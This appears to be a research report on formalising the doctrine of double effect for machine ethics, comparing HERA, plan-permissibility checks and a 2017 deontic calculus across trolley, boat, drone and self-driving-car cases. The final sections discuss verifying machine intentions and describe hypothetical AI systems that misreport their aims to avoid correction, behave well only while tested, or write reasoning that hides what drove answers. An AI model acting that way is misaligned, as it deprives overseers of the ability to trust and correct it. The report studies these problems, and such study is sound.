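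1. The action itself does not have a negative utility.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The agent intends some consequence with a positive utility.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The consequences caused by the action have a positive total utility.

If we force c1 to be false in the switch case, the five still survive, so the death is not a means. The total utility is −1 + 5 = 4, and the action complies. This total counts the five's *not* dying as a consequence. The printed definition of a direct consequence covers only variables such as c1, not their negations, so it would give −1. F2 has a similar problem with averted deaths, though here the paper's worked examples clearly count negations.

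HERA has an advantage when the victim is also the beneficiary. In one example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief that motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. Blocking the false belief breaks this chain, so HERA classifies the belief as a means and forbids the lie.

HERA can also distinguish the two doctors that F4 could not. One gives a drug that relieves pain and separately hastens death, so the equation for relief depends on the drug. The other gives a drug that ends pain only by killing, so the equation depends on the death. Blocking the death removes the relief only in the second case, and this can be tested without removing the patient from the model.

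The 2017 definition takes utilities as given, but HERA can represent uncertainty about them. In one example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good or bad, and it starts with a 50% belief that each action complies with double effect. Its belief about baking rises to 80% after it sees someone praise a cake, and its belief about killing then falls to 20% after it sees someone condemn a death. An engineer would still have to decide how sure the robot must be before it acts.

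### The same boat under both definitions

Another of HERA's examples is a boat that will sink because it is carrying too much weight. The crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person into the sea, where he will die. The equations are:

```
a1   throw him overboard
c1   the boat sinks              c1 := not a1
c2   the biggest person dies     c2 := a1 or c1      utility -1
c3   the other three die         c3 := c1            utility -3
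```

According to Lindner and colleagues, double effect permits throwing him overboard because he will die either way, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death.

To apply the 2017 definition, suppose the crew acts at time 1 and he is dead from time 2. If the crew does nothing, all four people are dead from time 4. As before, each person has a utility of −1 for every moment they are dead, and we compare acting with doing nothing. We worked out the results for the 2017 definition ourselves.

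| Question | HERA | 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action itself wrong? | Passes, if throwing has a utility of 0 | F1 passes, if no axiom forbids throwing |
| Does the agent intend some good? | Passes: the crew intend the three to survive | F3a passes, if the axioms record that intention |
| Does the agent intend harm? | Passes: his death is not in the set of intentions | F3b passes, if no such intention is provable |
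| Is the harm a means? | Passes | F4 depends on how the axioms describe the weight |
| Is the good great enough? | Passes: total utility 3 | F2 passes: gain of 19 at horizon 10 |

F4 permits the throw if the axioms list each person's weight and the boat's limit. Removing the statements that name the biggest person then also removes the excess weight, so the boat floats and his death counts as a side effect. If the axioms instead say only that the boat is overloaded at the start, that statement stays because it doesn't name him, but the throw that would have lightened the boat is removed. The boat then sinks, and his death counts as a means.

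HERA's one verdict, that the man may be thrown overboard, doesn't really depend on the fact that he would die anyway. Suppose he could have escaped in a one-person dinghy if the boat sank. The equation for his death becomes `c2 := a1`, so throwing him overboard now kills someone who would otherwise have lived. HERA still permits it, because the crew only need him off the boat, so blocking his death doesn't sink it, and the total utility is −1 + 3 = 2.

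This is the problem of closeness again. A programmer could make HERA forbid the throw by adding his being in the sea as a bad consequence and making the boat's survival depend on it. HERA's logic is much simpler than the calculus, but the programmer still has to choose the right description of the harm.

### Checking a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) apply double effect to the whole plan, because an action that looks harmful on its own may be necessary for a much greater good later in the plan. Their models also include events that happen at fixed times without the agent acting, such as the movement of a trolley. They criticise the 2017 planning rule for ignoring that different actions can serve different parts of a goal, and that several actions can jointly cause something.

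To test whether a harm is a means, they delete it from the effects of one or more of the agent's actions and run the plan again, skipping any action that has become impossible. If at least one choice of deletions makes the goal fail, the harm is a means. The test correctly identifies the death in the surgeon case as a means, because without it the transplant is impossible and the five are not saved.

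The test has to consider different selections because causes can combine in different ways. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, deleting only one leaves the room lit, so we have to delete both to see a difference. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light as it was, so we have to delete only one.

In the planning paper, Lindner and colleagues permit throwing the switch and reject pushing the man off the footbridge. They reject the push because it has a negative utility and because the death is a means. The second reason depends on an odd feature of their model, in which the push immediately changes the man's state from on the bridge to dead on the track.

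If the push instead puts him on the track alive, and the trolley then kills him and stops, his death is an effect of the trolley's movement. The test deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, so it cannot count the death as a means. The push is still forbidden, but only because the programmer gave pushing a negative utility. In the loop case, where the agent throws a switch and the trolley causes the death, nothing else would forbid the action.

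Their version of proportionality also counts facts that have nothing to do with the plan, because it requires the final state to have a positive total utility. Suppose an agent saves one person by turning a trolley towards five others, and each survival has a utility of 1 and each death −1. The total is −4, so the plan fails. If we add ten people in a nearby café who were never in danger, the total becomes 6 and the plan passes. HERA avoids this by counting only the consequences that the action causes.

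The main theoretical result concerns how hard it is to check a plan:

| Principle | Complexity of checking a given plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no harm as a means | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Choose the best reachable outcome | PSPACE-complete |
| Prevent every avoidable harm | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a co-NP-complete problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, but there is probably no fast method that solves every case. Here, we can prove that a plan violates the means condition by naming the harm and the actions to delete it from, since anyone can then rerun the plan. To prove that the plan satisfies the condition, we may have to rule out every selection of actions. If 30 actions each cause the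 same harm, there are about a billion selections.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the check is difficult by encoding a standard logic problem in the choice of deletions. A method that could check every plan quickly would also solve that problem quickly, which computer scientists think is impossible. Simple cases are still easy to check. If each harm occurs as an effect of only one action, one rerun per harm is enough.

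PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. To show that a plan leads to the best outcome, the program has to compare that outcome with everything else the agent could have achieved, but to check double effect it only has to examine parts of the plan itself. Every check in the table eventually ends, whereas a search for a proof in the calculus may go on forever.

Later work used these checks to explain verdicts. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives an example in which the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a necessary reason why a plan is impermissible. Programmers can also use the HERA library. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II* lists Python and Prolog versions and a tutorial on moral planning.

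### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, imagine a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that is targeting an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue its mission and destroy the launcher, but the missile will harm the civilians.

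They check double effect with three rules. The decision must not be bad in itself, no bad fact may bring about a good one, and the bad facts must be proportional to the good ones. There is no operator for intention, because they assume that the drone never wants anything bad to happen. The principles give different verdicts:

| Principle | Block the missile | Continue the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
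| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how one compares harms and benefits |

The utilitarian verdict is undetermined without a ranking of people above goods. The deontological verdict depends on the assumption that both decisions are good in themselves.

Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues find this troubling and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. The 2017 definition also forbids blocking the missile, under F4, since leaving out the drone also removes its attempt to block the missile. The 2019 exception for self-sacrifice does not apply, because it requires all the bad effects to fall on the agent, and here the factory is also under threat.

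Whether the drone may continue depends on how we extend proportionality from single facts to sets of facts. One method requires each harm to be proportional to at least one benefit. The mission passes this test because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe. The other method requires each benefit to justify at least one harm. The mission fails this test because keeping the drone undamaged does not justify harming civilians.

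Neither method is satisfactory. If each harm must be justified by some benefit, a single benefit can justify any number of separate harms, because the harms are never added together. If each benefit must justify some harm, an extra harm can make a decision acceptable. For example, if continuing the mission also scratched the drone's paint, every benefit would be great enough to justify the scratch, so the decision would pass despite the harm to the civilians.

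The rules can also leave an agent with no acceptable choice. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is bad in itself and uses his death as a means, while doing nothing fails proportionality because five people die and only one is saved. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that a machine should consider several ethical principles, but it would then need a way to choose between them when they conflict.

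### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

Suppose a bystander knows that the five will survive if and only if the man on the side track dies. If a logic lets us replace a statement with one the agent knows to be equivalent, it implies that a bystander who intends the rescue also intends the death. The calculus avoids this problem by leaving out the replacement rule. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) also rejects the inference, and gives a logic in which agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee. It proves that this logic is sound and complete. Govindarajulu and colleagues had left the corresponding proof for ShadowProver as future work.

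In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) instead judges an action together with its purpose. The test is whether the action would still achieve that purpose if everyone with the same purpose acted the same way. Making a false promise to get travel money fails, because nobody would then believe such promises. Operating on a willing patient to save her life passes, although a blanket rule against cutting people would forbid it.

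This logic uses purposes, but it cannot easily express double effect. Under one of Olson's rules, an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, so a bystander who wills the rescue would also will the foreseen death. The calculus leaves out a rule that would have the same effect. Adding double effect to Olson's logic would require changing his rule first.

Uncertainty presents a separate difficulty. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that the plan checks of Lindner and colleagues assume that every action has a certain result. In their main example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so his chance of surviving both is only 16%. If he steals the insulin, the possible outcomes are:

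| Outcome of stealing | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both live | 60% |
| Only Hal dies | 15% |
| Only Carla dies | 15% |
| Both die | 10% |

Kolker and colleagues evaluate a decision in hindsight for each possible outcome. An outcome gives reason for regret if it violates a moral theory and another action, which was less likely to violate that theory, could have avoided the violation. Their program ranks actions by their probability of such regret, lowest first.

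Carla's death would not help Hal, so it would be a side effect of stealing her insulin. To apply double effect, we would instead have to decide whether raising his chance of survival from 16% to 75% justifies exposing her to a 25% risk of death. The 2017 definition cannot express this comparison because the calculus has no probabilities.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, complain that most work in machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. Their method represents ethical rules as a network and searches it for missing, inconsistent, circular or redundant rules. Checking for circularity would be useful for the gun-locking system, whose main rule risks being circular, although a structural check cannot establish whether a rule is morally right.

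Double effect has also appeared in written instructions for AI. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent". One of the constitution's articles forbids intending harm as a means or an end, but treats harm foreseen as a side effect as "potentially permissible". Unlike the formal definitions, it gives no procedure for deciding whether a harm is intended or only foreseen.

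An article in a constitution does not show that a language model can apply the distinction. A better test would use pairs like Ned's and Oscar's cases, which differ in whether the death is a means but not in how the agent acts. The experimenter should present each story in a separate session and write new stories with the same structure, since the originals may have been in the model's training data. Varying physical contact separately would also be useful.

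### Reproduction and deployment of the 2017 version

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no independent group that had reproduced the 2017 simulations or deployed the calculus version of double effect, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. The applications described in the previous section, including the gun-locking simulations, came from Bringsjord's group.

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, a 2022 survey by other researchers, discusses the definition alongside work by Lindner and colleagues and Berreby and colleagues. It also repeats the claim that triple effect is a stronger version of double effect, which the loop case contradicts.

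Govindarajulu and Bringsjord linked to ShadowProver, the combined program and the axioms for both simulations, so lack of access does not seem to be the main obstacle to reproducing the work. They also called deployment in existing systems a "guaranteed-to-be-fruitful" short-term aim. An independent run with the linked files could settle several questions the paper leaves open, such as which version of F1 the program used, how it calculated F2, and what horizon it chose.

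## Whether intention matters to permissibility, and how a machine's intention is found

Under condition F3b, two agents who do exactly the same thing can get different verdicts if only one of them has a recorded intention to cause the harm. Many philosophers object that what someone may do depends on the facts of the situation, not on their state of mind. The condition is also difficult to apply in practice, because a program can't check it until somebody has found out what the machine intends.

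### One switch, two aims

Moschella gives two cases that differ only in the bystander's aim. A runaway trolley threatens five people, and the person on the side track is a local politician whose policies the bystander thinks are harmful. One bystander turns the trolley only to save the five. Another turns it both to save the five and to kill the politician to end her policies. Moschella judges that the first acts rightly and the second wrongly.

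Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon defend the view that either both bystanders may turn the trolley or neither may. In Thomson's example, a doctor's patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. She found it implausible that the doctor's permission to give the drug depends on whether he intends the death as a means of ending the pain or regards it as a side effect. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, she calls the argument from double effect a bad one.

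Scanlon makes the same point about war. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes his example of a prime minister whose air force commander describes a planned raid that will destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, which will probably also weaken public support for the war. If the commander asks whether the raid is permissible, it would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander would intend. The commander needs to know about the plant, the civilians and the likely effect on the war. Holton traces the criticism to an idea that Holton himself at first finds compelling, that in deliberating we should "look outward, to the action".

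Scanlon also explains why the doctrine seems right to so many people. We use moral principles to decide what to do, and afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a man promises to sell you his house and then sells it to someone else for more money. The sale is wrong because he had promised the house to you. His greed is a fault in how he decided, but we may mistake it for the reason the sale is wrong. In Scanlon's view, people make the same mistake when they say that the terror bomber's intention makes his act wrong.

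Scanlon therefore needs another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. His principle is that armed forces may use deadly force only where they can expect a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and only if the harm to civilians is proportionate and as small as possible. Frightening civilians is not an advantage of that kind. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he discusses a similar pair of medical cases. In one, a doctor gives a scarce drug to five patients and a sixth dies without it. In the other, the doctor withholds the drug from one patient so that he will die and his organs can save five. In his published exchange with Dancy, Scanlon argues that the benefit in cases like the second does not justify an exception to the duty to give aid. But five people live in both cases, so he still has to explain why their survival justifies withholding the drug in only one.

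Scanlon thinks intention still affects blame and what he calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance for other people of the agent's willingness to do it for a given reason. He allows that permissibility sometimes depends on meaning. Markoč (2016) takes the stricter view that an intention is never in itself a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden.

Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, shows what follows if acting with a bad intention is seriously wrong. You can save either five swimmers or your rival, who is drowning elsewhere, and you know that if you save the five, you will do so partly because you want him dead. You may then have to let the five drown to avoid acting with that intention. Nye then adds mind-readers who will save a child if, and only if, you save the five partly with the intention that your rival die. Your rival drowns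 either way, so refusing to act with that intention would let the child die and achieve nothing except a purer motive, which Nye calls narcissistic.

Another argument is that morality cannot forbid acting with a certain intention because nobody can choose intentions at will. If a billionaire offered you a million dollars for intending tonight to drink a mild poison tomorrow, you could not form the intention just to get the money. Nye thinks this argument misses the main problem because it depends on how our brains happen to work. The argument is even weaker for machines, since a programmer can change a planner's goal directly.

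### Defending the condition on intention

One reply is that intention shapes everything else an agent does. Moschella points out that the tactical bomber will choose an hour when few civilians are about and use his most accurate bombs, whereas the terror bomber will plan the raid to kill them. That is a good reason to find out what a pilot intends before giving him an aircraft, but it concerns his other choices. If the raid, the hour and the bombs are already fixed, we learn nothing more from his intention about what this raid will do.

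Holton connects double effect with moral resolutions, which people form when calm to resist bad judgment later. In a war or after a terrorist attack, a policy such as torture can seem justified. On this approach, a resolution never to aim at civilians could help a commander who no longer trusts his own weighing of harms and benefits. A sceptic could accept the resolution as a safeguard without accepting that a raid's permissibility depends on what the pilot intends.

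Moschella also argues that intention matters to the people harmed. Only the first bystander can honestly tell the politician's widower that he acted solely to save the five, and most widowers would care about this. Nye gives the best answer in the case of the drowned rival. The rival's parents could say that their son is just as dead, and that a hidden insult is nothing compared with another child's life. The widower has a reason to think worse of the second bystander, but that is not a reason for the bystander to have let five people die.

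Moschella and Scanlon disagree more deeply about what an act is. Moschella, like Aquinas, holds that this depends partly on the agent's intention. On this view, someone who shoots an attacker to rid the community of a criminal commits homicide, whereas someone who fires the same shot only to get away acts in self-defence. If this is right, the two bystanders do different things, and Scanlon assumes what he needs to prove when he treats intention as merely a fact about how they decided. Moschella adds that he gives no reason for limiting force in war to military targets. Her own reason is that choosing to destroy a basic good such as life is always wrong.

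Moschella accepts that this defence depends on a wider theory, broadly natural law, in which intention helps to define absolutely forbidden acts. That conflicts with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that double effect "in a sense rises above" debates about which ethical theory is best. They cite ordinary moral judgment and the role of intention in law in support. Wołk similarly notes that medical codes and the American military's law of war manual use the doctrine without basing it on any theory. But common use does not answer Scanlon, who is trying to explain away the doctrine's appeal.

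The law also gives less support than Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest. Roughley explains in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that in English and American law a killer can commit murder without aiming at death, if he knowingly accepts that his act is sufficiently likely to cause it. The most important legal line is between knowledge and recklessness, so the terror bomber and a tactical bomber who is certain of the deaths fall on the same side.

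Roughley thinks that probability explains much of the intuition that intention matters. People usually aim at results they think they can achieve, whereas a side effect may be only a remote risk, and we are more responsible for a result the more likely we think it is. A fair test of double effect must therefore make the deaths equally certain in both raids. When they are, he finds no difference in the agent's control over the deaths, and so no difference in responsibility.

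Wołk describes two more bombers that Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses to challenge Scanlon's explanation. An altruistic terror bomber kills civilians only because he expects this to shorten the war and save more civilians overall. A selfish tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory only for money and does not care about the civilians who die. The selfish pilot seems to reason worse, but the doctrine condemns the altruist's raid. If people share that verdict, they are not simply mistaking a bad decision process for a forbidden act. Wołk replies that the altruist fails to deliberate adequately, but this is hard to accept because the altruist considers the casualties and ignores his own profit. The example is good evidence against Scanlon's diagnosis, but it does not show that the altruist's intention makes his raid wrong, because Scanlon's principle about military advantage gives the same verdict.

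### Double effect without intention

Nye rejects the condition on intention but wants to keep the doctrine. He shows that simply forbidding any act whose good effect depends on a harm, whatever the agent intends, gives an absurd result. Suppose you can save either two swimmers or one, and if the one drowns, surgeons will use his organs to save three patients. This rule would forbid saving the two. But saving the two is plainly permissible if there are no patients, and it is hard to see how saving three more people could make it wrong.

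Condition F4 contains this mistake. In this report's own application of F4, the drowned swimmer's death counts as a means to the three patients' survival, because if we leave him out, there are no organs and the patients die. F4 allows no harm to be a means to any good effect, so it forbids saving the two, though it would permit saving them if there were no patients.

Nye's solution is to discount the benefit. If an act helps some people at the expense of others, that help counts for less as a reason to act, but the fact that it comes at their expense is not itself a reason against the act. The reason not to push the man off the footbridge is that he will die, and the survival of the five does not outweigh this because it comes at his expense. The same reasoning applies to someone who could warn the man that another person is creeping up to push him but keeps quiet.

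Nye gives no numbers, but we can add his idea to a simple version of F2 that counts lives:

```
score  =  lives saved directly
          +  w × lives saved at the victim's expense
          −  lives lost

w is between 0 and 1
```

| Case | Score | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley, saving two | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Push P3, saving two | 2w − 1 | −0.6 |
| Save two swimmers, with three patients waiting | 2 + 3w − 1 | 1.6 |

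With the 2017 threshold of 0.5, turning the trolley and saving the swimmers both pass and the push fails, without the need for an intention operator. With the same weight, pushing one man to save ten would score 1 and pass. That would trouble an absolutist, but Nye leaves room for exceptions when the harm prevented is radically greater. The program would still need a reliable way to decide which benefits come at someone's expense, and the deletion test in F4 often gets this wrong.

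A purely causal test can also condemn people for bad luck. In Roughley's example, a pilot bombs a munitions depot, knowing that children nearby will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. If their deaths count as a means because of what actually happened, the raid was impermissible, though it would have been permissible had it achieved nothing. Nye would reply that we should distinguish whether the facts justified an act from whether the agent reasoned well on his evidence. Whether F4 is open to the objection depends largely on what the programmer puts in Γ. If Γ contains only what the pilot knew, F4 tests the chain of causes he expected, but if it contains everything that happened, Roughley's objection applies.

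### Two cars and a dog

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord apply the philosophical dispute to engineering with an example of two self-driving cars. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the first car, d1, complies with the 2017 definition, because the second, d2, likes killing dogs and intends to do so.

On Scanlon's view, both swerves are permissible, because the human and the dog are in the same danger from either car. This looks right, because d2's only alternative is to hit the human, which would avoid the bad intention but kill a person, and would presumably fail F2. If engineers used the definition as a filter that blocks every non-compliant action, d2 would have no action left.

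A defender of the intention condition could say that d2 ought to make the same swerve for a better reason. A person might be able to do that, but a program usually cannot change its goals in the moment before a collision. The defender has a stronger case for saying that something is badly wrong with d2, because it may chase a dog on an empty road, where d1 will avoid it.

F3b is better used by a regulator deciding whether to allow d2 on the road, because d2's intentions indicate what it will do elsewhere. A controller choosing whether to hit a human or a dog should not reject the better collision because of d2's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose using the definition both to build new systems and to verify existing ones, but the intention condition suits verification much better than moment-to-moment control.

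### What a system must reveal

To verify d2, someone must be able to discover that it wants to kill dogs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set out a gray-box requirement. At any time, a verifier must be able to state, if true:

1. what the system intends and does not intend, written (¬)I(a, t, φ);
2. what the system is forbidden to do.

The formula printed for the second item, ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), expresses a permission, so it has the same extra negation as F1. The first item is more demanding than it looks because it also covers what the system does *not* intend. With that information, a verifier could use the stricter version of F3b, which few agents could otherwise pass.

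The requirement is named for its position between two extremes. A white-box system is one whose intentions, beliefs and knowledge we can read with full confidence. A black-box system takes in information and produces actions, and the authors say it is impossible to verify. If we let it report its intentions in words, we would be relying on its honesty. A car that liked killing dogs and expected its makers to correct this would have a reason to deny it, so its report could be exactly the same as an honest car's.

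The calculus's rule for communication gives a further reason not to treat a report as proof. If d2 reports that it does not intend to kill the dog, the verifier can derive only:

```
B(verifier, t, B(d2, t, not I(d2, t, dead(dog))))
```

This formula concerns what d2 believes about its intentions. Even a sincere system could be mistaken about them, and no rule lets us infer from the formula that d2 lacks the intention.

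### From preferences to intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that we cannot work out a machine's intentions from the utility function it maximises. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but most rational people do not intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach.

The example shows that utility alone is not enough to identify an intention, but it leaves open whether we can derive intentions from utility together with beliefs and available actions. The authors themselves think that an intention requires at least utility and a perceived chance of success. A low chance does not always rule out an intention. Someone who buys a lottery ticket thinks that he will probably lose, but he buys it in order to win. Whether he intends to win depends on whether the prospect of winning explains why he buys the ticket.

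The example of the two cars assumes that they have the same utility function, which also depends on whose utilities we mean. The designers supply μ, so it can be the same for both cars, whatever their own preferences. If "utility function" meant the car's own preferences, d2's liking for dead dogs would make its function different from d1's.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, derive intentions from a causal model, the agent's probabilities and the agent's own utilities. Their idea is to imagine that an outcome is guaranteed. If the agent then no longer has a reason to prefer the action, he was acting to get that outcome. In simplified form:

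```
By doing a, the agent intends to affect X  if

    X belongs to a set Y such that some alternative action,
    with everything in Y fixed as a would leave it,
    is at least as good for the agent as doing a,

    and no smaller set within Y has this property
```

A further clause specifies which value of X he intends, namely the one he most prefers among those he thinks possible.

We can apply this to the push case. The equations and figures are this report's own, with a utility of −1 for each death:

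```
hit        :=  push         the trolley hits P3
P3_dies    :=  hit
stops      :=  hit
pair_die   :=  not stops    P1 and P2 die
```

Pushing leads to one death, so its utility is −1, and doing nothing has a utility of −2. We now suppose, for each outcome in turn, that the outcome is guaranteed and the agent does not push.

| Guaranteed outcome | Who dies if he does not push | Utility | Intended? |
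|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 survive | Nobody | 0 | Yes |
| The trolley stops | Nobody | 0 | Yes |
| The trolley hits P3 | P3 | −1 | Yes |
| P3 dies | All three | −3 | No |

The agent intends the collision but not the death, which is the problem of closeness. Moschella likewise thinks the pusher in the footbridge case uses the man's body to stop the trolley but does not intend his death. She thinks the push is wrong because it is unfair to force this on him. The push would therefore satisfy F3b if only deaths counted as bad effects, but would fail it if the designer also assigned a negative utility to being hit by a trolley.

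In the switch case, guaranteeing that P3 is hit does not save the other two unless the agent turns the trolley, so he does not intend the collision. This test separates means from side effects without anyone specifying the intentions by hand.

The result is more surprising in the loop case, where P1 and P2 survive only if the trolley both leaves the main track and hits P3. If we guarantee only the collision and the agent does not turn the switch, P1 and P2 still die, so the collision is not intended. This result agrees with Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, but F4's verdict does not.

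The definition can also detect a man who turns the trolley out of hatred. Suppose he values P3's death at +1 and each of the other deaths at −1. Turning the trolley is worth 1 to him. If P1 and P2 were guaranteed to survive, doing nothing would be worth only 0, so he would still turn it. He loses his reason to act only if we guarantee both their survival and P3's death, so he intends both.

Moschella's politician example is a harder test of the definition. Both bystanders might, on balance, prefer the politician dead, but one ignores that preference and acts only to save the five, while the other acts on it. Their utilities, beliefs and options are the same, so the definition has to give them the same intentions. This example supports the claim that preferences do not determine intentions better than the million-dollar example does.

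On Roughley's account of intention, an agent often chooses a package of results but intends only the part he takes as his reason for choosing it. Someone may hope that a party wins an election because it will reduce poverty, while accepting that it will also bring repression. People can even welcome a result without aiming at it. To apply this account to a machine, we would need to know which consideration led to its decision, and a list of its preferences does not include that.

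Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop the idea of guaranteed outcomes for learning systems. They apply it to policies, which specify what an agent does in each circumstance, so an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. They also use it to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from behaviour. If an agent changes its choice when an outcome is guaranteed, that is evidence that it was acting to bring the outcome about.

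For the two cars, a tester could make the human safe whatever happens and see whether the car still hits the dog. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered only self-reports from black-box systems, but this test could expose d2 without inspecting its internals or questioning it. However, the test works only if the car believes that the human is safe, and a system that recognises the test could behave well until it is over. A pattern of choices is also only evidence of intention, whereas F3a requires proof.

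The "intention quotient" in *Towards Responsible AI* is a number, while the other definitions give a yes or a no. Anyone who used it in F3b would have to decide how high it must be for an intention to count, and a cautious regulator might choose a very different threshold from a car manufacturer.

### The aims of current models

The 2017 paper includes deep neural networks among the systems its method could verify, provided they expose the necessary information. For a planner, that information is the list of goals its designer wrote. A large language model has no comparable list. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but they cannot reliably translate those numbers into statements about what it intends, so it is not a white box in the paper's sense.

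Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of a bad aim. This is more informative than asking a model to state its aim, but the reasoning is also model output, and it may leave out what led to the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Language models therefore do not meet the gray-box requirement. If a verifier recorded only intentions that were certain, a language model would usually pass F3b and fail F3a, like any agent whose aims are unknown. Allowing probable intentions would make the definition usable, but the 2017 calculus cannot be used to reason from uncertain evidence about aims.
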